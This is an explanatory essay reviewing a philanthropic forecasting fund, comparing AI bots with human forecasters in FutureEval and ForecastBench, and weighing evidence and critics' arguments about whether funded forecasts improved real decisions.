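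The contests, now called FutureEval, cover subjects from elections to space. In the spring of 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. It used the questions that only bots had answered to choose a team of ten bots, so that it wouldn't pick bots that had merely been lucky against the Pros. It then combined each team's forecasts and compared the two teams question by question. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

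| Contest | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The newest figures come from Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The Pros' lead that summer was far too small to distinguish from luck. They did better as individuals, and four of the ten beat every bot, though nine had done so in the spring.

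Bots sometimes beat the Pros by sticking more closely to the status quo. The Pros gave a 78% chance that Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, reasoning that he had gone in the two previous years and was often with Donald Trump. Metaculus recorded a bot forecast of 20%, and Musk did not attend.

Mantic, one of the program's grantees, came fourth among the 173 bots in the spring. FutureSearch, another grantee, had an average score good enough for the top five but answered only 51 questions and finished 41st.

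### Where the two tests agree

In both tests, the best AI forecasters and the best humans now score too close to separate. The tests have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more convincing. Good Judgment's complaint about ForecastBench's old human forecasts doesn't apply to Metaculus, whose Pros forecast in the same season as the bots. ForecastBench scores far more AI forecasts, while each Metaculus comparison before the summer used only about a hundred questions or fewer. With so few questions, the spring result was consistent with anything from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37.

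| | ForecastBench | Metaculus contests |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Probabilities, half of them about statistical series | Probabilities, multiple choice and quantities |
| Human side | Median of superforecasters, July 2024 | Team of ten Pros, same season |
| AI side | Individual systems | Combined forecast of the ten best bots |

FRI saw AI catch up fairly steadily, while the Metaculus bots seemed to fall further behind until mid-2025 and then almost closed the gap by the following spring. The apparent decline could easily be noise, because each contest had so few questions. Pooling also makes the Metaculus bots look better than they are individually. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, compared with −1.25 for the team of ten.

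A third contest, the Metaculus Cup, is open to both humans and bots. Robert de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

### Rare, distant and conditional questions

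These contests reward accuracy on questions that resolve soon, and many of the questions have little uncertainty. In half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. FRI does ask for forecasts up to ten years ahead, but even the outcomes of the three-year forecasts from its first round won't be known until July 2027. Testing forecasts of rare disasters could take indefinitely long.

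To get around the wait, FRI has started testing AI models on a computer game. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities and fight wars. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts what will happen later, and the researchers then play the game forward to check. Errors in numerical forecasts were 4.8 times as large 210 turns ahead as they were 30 turns ahead. Some increase is unavoidable, because more can happen in a longer time. It is more worrying that a model underestimated the risk of a civilisation's treasury running low. The model gave a figure and assigned only a 10% chance to the treasury falling below it, but at the longest horizons this happened about half the time. Freeciv is much simpler than the real world, so the size of this error may not carry over, but a forecaster that underestimated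 the risk of bad outcomes this much would be a poor guide to catastrophes.

Conditional forecasts, on which Coefficient Giving placed most hope, are also hard to score. If a government never adopts a carbon tax, nobody learns whether the forecast of emissions under it was right. FRI tested AI models on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to a year later thought the models had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

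Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose a party is more likely to win an election when the economy is already bad. A forecaster should then expect a weak economy if that party wins, even if its policies would do no harm. A policymaker needs to know what effect the victory would have. In Freeciv, researchers can measure this kind of effect by copying a saved game, changing one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and playing both versions. In a pilot, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the unchanged game and 0.360 after a change of government, which is worse than answering 50% to every question. Its score stayed almost the same when researchers added an "if" condition that didn't change the game, so the conditional wording was not the main problem. Lee and colleagues regard these pilots as demonstrations, and stronger models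 may do better.

Like human forecasters, AI forecasters also tend to underestimate AI. Alexander reported that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which it has since done. This weakness matters because AI was one of the two subjects the fund most wanted forecasts about.

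## Whether the forecasts changed decisions

FRI's forecasting research helped shape at least one large funding decision, Open Philanthropy's own call for AI benchmarks in late 2023, and its forecasts have reached governments through official reports. Nobody has shown publicly that a government, an AI company or a funder made a better decision because of them. FRI and other forecasting organisations say they have influenced important decisions but cannot give details. Outsiders therefore have to rely on citations and on statements from people who mostly have a stake in the answer.

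### Tereick's defence

Tereick argued in February 2024 that, in theory, forecasting should improve decisions by providing more accurate information. Critics took the small market for judgmental forecasts as a sign that this failed in practice. Tereick suggested a free-rider problem as one explanation. He also replied that model-based forecasting was already a large industry in finance, marketing and sports, and that judgmental forecasting might follow once someone solved the harder problem of making it useful. He added that forecasting took so little of Open Philanthropy's budget that it didn't have to become a multi-billion-dollar industry to justify its cost. The small budget share limits how much the funder could lose, but it doesn't show that the same money would have done less good elsewhere.

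Critics repeatedly pointed to the lack of customers for forecasts. One pointed out that even a slight improvement on experts' forecasts should be worth billions to banks and insurers. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, blamed executives' incentives, saying that a manager bears all the embarrassment of bad predictions but receives only a small share of the gains from good ones. A third commenter objected that this doesn't explain why business owners, who would receive the gains, aren't paying for forecasts either.

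Tereick's test of success was whether people had thought hard about what forecasting adds to decisions. A commenter called MWStory had already applied a similar test to INFER, the platform built for US policymakers, by asking who read its reports, whether its question writers understood the available policy options, and whether they were in regular contact with senior officials. The activity totals in RAND's archive don't include this information.

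Tereick's example of success was the XPT, FRI's 2022 tournament on existential risk. He said it had changed the beliefs of some effective altruists and that this had affected spending and careers, but he gave no figures and didn't name a grant or a career. A pseudonymous critic, who also gave no figures, had doubted this kind of influence because superforecasters worried much less about extinction than most effective altruists did, yet the movement seemed to spend its money as before.

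### Citations that outsiders can check

Josh Rosenberg of FRI gave a more specific example in 2026. He said the XPT had partly inspired Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better AI benchmarks, and that FRI had been told this.

The published call supports him. In it, Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks could not settle how soon AI agents would transform the economy or become dangerous. As evidence, it cited the XPT, whose worried and sceptical participants had agreed about benchmarks such as MATH and MMLU but not about the danger. It also cited early results from FRI's follow-up project with the two camps, which suggested that harder and more realistic tests might change people's minds. Open Philanthropy later awarded $25 million through the call.

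This is the best-documented case of forecasts influencing a decision, but the influence depended little on their accuracy. Participants badly underestimated progress on both benchmarks, but Open Philanthropy needed to know only that the two camps agreed about them. The case is also weak evidence of the forecasting program's influence, because both the tournament and the call came before the program opened. Open Philanthropy and FRI also had close ties. Open Philanthropy was FRI's main known funder, thanked FRI's Ezra Karger for comments on a draft, and later funded ForecastBench through the same call. It might have issued the call without the XPT, since it also cited the surprising progress of models like GPT-4.

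Rosenberg's claim that major policy reports cite FRI is also true. The clearest example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In the foreword, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that the report used new research from FRI and the OECD to help policymakers see the range of possible outcomes. The report gives FRI's expert forecasts for AI's electricity use and for scores on the FrontierMath benchmark. It also uses FRI's research to support the view that self-driving vehicles will still be in limited use in 2030.

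A citation brought the experts' median FrontierMath forecasts for 2027 and 2030 to governments in February 2026, but by that September models had passed both. An official who planned around the median would have been badly misled. However, Bengio and colleagues also described a scenario in which AI matched people at most cognitive work by 2030, and they urged governments to prepare for several scenarios. They made no policy recommendations, so it is hard to trace any government's decision to the forecasts.

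RAND, itself a grantee of the program, published another of these reports. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cited FRI's expert panel for its view that AI would probably be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. It also cited the panel's disagreements. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. The report cited the XPT to warn that skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to transformative events decades away. Language models drafted most of the report, with human researchers directing and checking them, so the citations are slightly weaker evidence that policy analysts sought out FRI's work.

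Sarma and colleagues also concluded that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a forecast rarely tells them what difference their own choice would make. Suppose a disaster would cost L and a precaution costs C. The precaution is worth buying, on average, if

C < L × (p₀ − p₁),

where p₀ is the probability of disaster without the precaution and p₁ the probability with it. If the disaster would cost $100 million and the precaution $5 million, the precaution has to lower the probability by more than five percentage points. A forecast that the disaster is 20% likely supplies p₀ at best. The official still doesn't know whether the precaution would bring the risk down to 19% or to 5%, and the decision depends on that. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommended conditional forecasts, as Coefficient Giving had. They added that planning based on forecasts rarely develops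 without direction from senior officials.

### Confidential work

The most important uses Rosenberg reported are the hardest to check, as he said confidentiality prevented him from sharing many of the details. He said FRI's work, mostly on biological and cyber risks, had informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will add as its models become more capable. FRI had also advised senior US national security officials, and its ForecastBench results had interested decision-makers in that field. It had given presentations to bodies including the US Congressional Budget Office and Britain's technology ministry, and completed commissioned research for Coefficient Giving's grantmaking.

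Confidentiality is normal in this kind of work, so the lack of detail is not a reason to think Rosenberg is wrong. But even if all his examples are true, some would be much stronger evidence than others. Officials can attend a presentation and change nothing. A company can consult FRI about a safety policy and then adopt the policy it would have adopted anyway, which is what one sceptical reader thought had happened. To show that a forecast improved a decision, FRI would have to describe what the company planned beforehand, what it did afterwards and why the change was for the better. FRI has given such details mainly to its funders and asked them to judge the value of the work. Rosenberg hopes to publish more cases later.

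### Open Philanthropy's predictions about its own grants

Open Philanthropy has published far more about its own forecasts. Its *Internal Forecasts* explains that staff began recording numerical predictions in early 2016 to bring out the assumptions behind their grants and check them later. When recommending a grant, the responsible employee could add predictions, such as a 70% chance that the recipient would have staff in at least two European countries outside the UK by a given date. Once the grant was approved, the predictions went into a database. The same employee usually marked them true or false later, often when deciding whether to recommend a renewal.

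By 16 March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready for scoring. They had marked 382 true and 361 false. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) uses these 743 to measure the organisation's accuracy. Calibration was reasonably good. The main exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence. Only slightly more than half of these came true, but there were just eight of them. Long-range predictions were about as accurate as short-range ones, possibly because staff avoided long-range questions that looked too difficult.

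The average Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time. Statisticians can divide the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates the events that will happen from those that won't. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened, and peaks at 0.25 when half of them do. Prieto put resolution at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. With uncertainty at 0.250, the calibration error must have been about 0.004, so perfect calibration would have improved the score very little. The larger problem was that staff couldn't reliably tell which grants would meet their goals. Muehlhauser attributed this to staff making most of the predictions in seconds or minutes, when good resolution requires research. Prieto wasn't sure that better resolution would be worth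 the extra time.

He also warned that the sample might be biased. Staff scored their own predictions, which might have led them to choose easy questions or resolve ambiguous cases in their own favour. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, many because the grant might still be renewed, and these may have differed from the ones already scored.

Even perfect calibration would not show that forecasting had led to better grants. An employee who recommended ten unpromising projects, gave each a 10% chance of success and saw one succeed would be perfectly calibrated. The predictions were part of a document recommending the grant, so staff had largely made up their minds by the time they wrote them. The database covered only approved grants, so it couldn't show whether Open Philanthropy was turning down better ones. Some predictions were also about the funder's own behaviour, such as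 an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant. To find out whether forecasting helped, Open Philanthropy would have needed to compare grants made with and without it. Prieto thought of the predictions as just one piece of evidence that its decision-makers considered.

### The argument over value for money

Eli Lifland made the most detailed criticism of the program's prospects in March 2024. He was working on AI forecasting himself and was affiliated with Sage, a grantee, and the forecasting group Samotsvety. In a comment on Tereick's announcement, he wrote that Metaculus and INFER seemed "underwhelming on publicly observable impact per dollar", judging them by their usefulness to important decision-makers, their user activity and the quality of the reasoning on the sites. He was sceptical that private influence made up for this. He thought most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants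 had much lower expected value than its AI safety grants.

Ozzie Gooen, who works in the field, replied that forecasting is a bit like accounting, which seldom produces one dramatic decision but keeps an organisation on a better course. He also took Open Philanthropy's willingness to pay for forecasts on its own questions as a sign that they were useful. Lifland said he would love this to be true and would change his mind if someone produced a convincing analysis, but nobody in the discussion had one. Lifland later said that his tone had been too harsh and that he wasn't confidently claiming the program shouldn't exist.

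Two years later, Marcus Abramovitch was much less cautious in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. He estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without producing demonstrably better decisions, while work on other causes had gotten hens out of cages and saved lives from malaria. Abramovitch had been the top forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market site, for about a year and had made a five-figure sum on Polymarket. He said he would therefore gain status if people considered forecasting useful.

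He expected defenders to appeal to hits-based giving, the practice of funding many risky projects in the hope that a few succeed spectacularly. But he argued that a funder taking this approach has to stop when the spectacular success doesn't come. He thought forecasting had survived because effective altruists enjoy it, and suggested that asking three smart people would be more informative for most questions.

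Rosenberg, whose organisation depends on this kind of funding, thought Abramovitch was using the wrong comparison. Distributing malaria nets produces results that people can count, he said, while FRI is more like a think tank or a public-data project such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread thinly among many users. Another commenter, who declared no stake, said most of the money for forecasting came from budgets for AI and long-term risks and would never have gone to hens or malaria. The comparison with think tanks explains why the evidence is thin, but it doesn't show that FRI is good value, because think tanks can also be a poor use of money. Rosenberg has been disappointed by most attempts to evaluate think tanks. He acknowledged that forecasting research had fallen far short of his hopes and that he was unsure it would have enough impact in future.

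Secrecy is also more likely to hide modest successes than the enormous one that hits-based giving requires. Defenders argue more convincingly that it is too early to judge. FRI was little more than three years old, and Rosenberg said most efforts to make forecasts directly useful to decision-makers had begun only in the last few years. A commenter from Founders Pledge, a charity that has made many forecasting grants, agreed that it was too early. This argument is stronger for FRI than for the platforms, since Open Philanthropy first supported Metaculus in 2019 and INFER's platforms in 2021.

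A researcher involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, disputed the claim that asking three people makes forecasting research unnecessary. Asking three people is a simple way of pooling forecasts, and research shows how to pool them better. In the platform's data, averaging people's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remaining error by about another 60%. She also said she now uses forecasts of results to help work out how many participants each of her experiments needs.

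The $100 million figure is doubtful too.

| Source of estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch | Nearly $100 million | Effective altruist spending on the whole field |
| Open Philanthropy, before its change of name | More than $44 million | 31 of its own grants |
| A commenter in 2026 | $15.9 million | The Forecasting Fund's grants in 2025 |
| Another commenter in 2026 | Perhaps $10 million a year | Forecasting grants from money for AI and long-term risks |

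Abramovitch had written that the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which sells forecasting work to organisations, had received millions of dollars in funding. A commenter from the centre said this was false and that most of its income came from clients. Abramovitch promised a correction and explained that he had taken his totals from the funder's spreadsheets. But the funder's published figures are well below $100 million. Adding the 2025 grants to Open Philanthropy's count would give only about $60 million, even if the count included none of them. The other $40 million would have to come from other funders, investments in companies such as Manifold and any grants missing from both figures.

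If forecasting produced nothing of value, his case holds despite the correction, because $44 million was still too much to spend on it. The correction matters more to someone who thinks there were some benefits, because halving the cost doubles the benefit per dollar.

### Forecasting inside institutions

Some people who earn their living from forecasting agreed with much of Abramovitch's criticism but drew a different conclusion. The Swift Centre commenter thought that forecasting had probably received too much money, most of it misspent on platforms and research. He thought a few hundred thousand dollars could keep a site like Metaculus running as a public service, and that the rest should have paid for forecasters to work directly with decision-makers. He said the centre had done this for leading AI companies, though he could not give specifics, and was advising a British minister's team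 on a central policy. In his view, philanthropists had never funded such work, and people were now concluding that forecasting was useless.

About 96% of the money in the known grants went to platforms and research, which partly supports him. But "never" is too strong. Open Philanthropy paid for INFER specifically to answer policymakers' questions, and Coefficient Giving says the fund also supported projects promoting forecasting for high-stakes decisions. INFER's example suggests that building a platform for officials does not show that they use it. The Swift Centre also has an obvious interest in persuading funders to pay for the service it sells. But it has paying clients, which is the evidence of usefulness that critics of the program asked for in 2024. Clients who pay expect to benefit, though they could be wrong.

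The Founders Pledge commenter, a superforecaster giving a personal view, had investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Almost everyone interviewed considered accurate forecasts a side effect and valued the process because it made colleagues ask useful questions, expose their disagreements and break down their reasoning. The commenter doubted that more precise calibration was worth pursuing, because no important institution would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one. The earlier formula shows why this is usually true, since the difference matters only when acting and not acting are almost equally good choices.

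If institutions benefit from the process of forecasting rather than from the forecasts themselves, accuracy scores are the wrong measure of success, but they make up most of what researchers know about funded forecasts. An institution might also get many of the same benefits from structured debate without probabilities. Funders would need to compare the two before paying for forecasting in particular.

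### No published evaluation

No outside organisation appears to have published an evaluation of the program, and Coefficient Giving has not published one either. Its description of the closed fund lists the aims and the kinds of work supported, but no results. The researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decision-making in her field. A similar trial with government officials would be a much better answer to Abramovitch's challenge than more citations.

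The closure doesn't settle the argument, because Coefficient Giving gave no reason for it and still funds some forecasting. It may have decided that most forecasting was poor value, or that the best projects belonged with its work on AI. FRI's confidential reports may have given it better evidence than outsiders have, but it hasn't said what it concluded from them. Abramovitch welcomed the closure but expected Coefficient Giving to spend at least $5 million on forecasting in 2026 or 2027. Another commenter under *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* thought the new grants would be more useful, because they would presumably have to meet the same criteria as other grants from the same fund.
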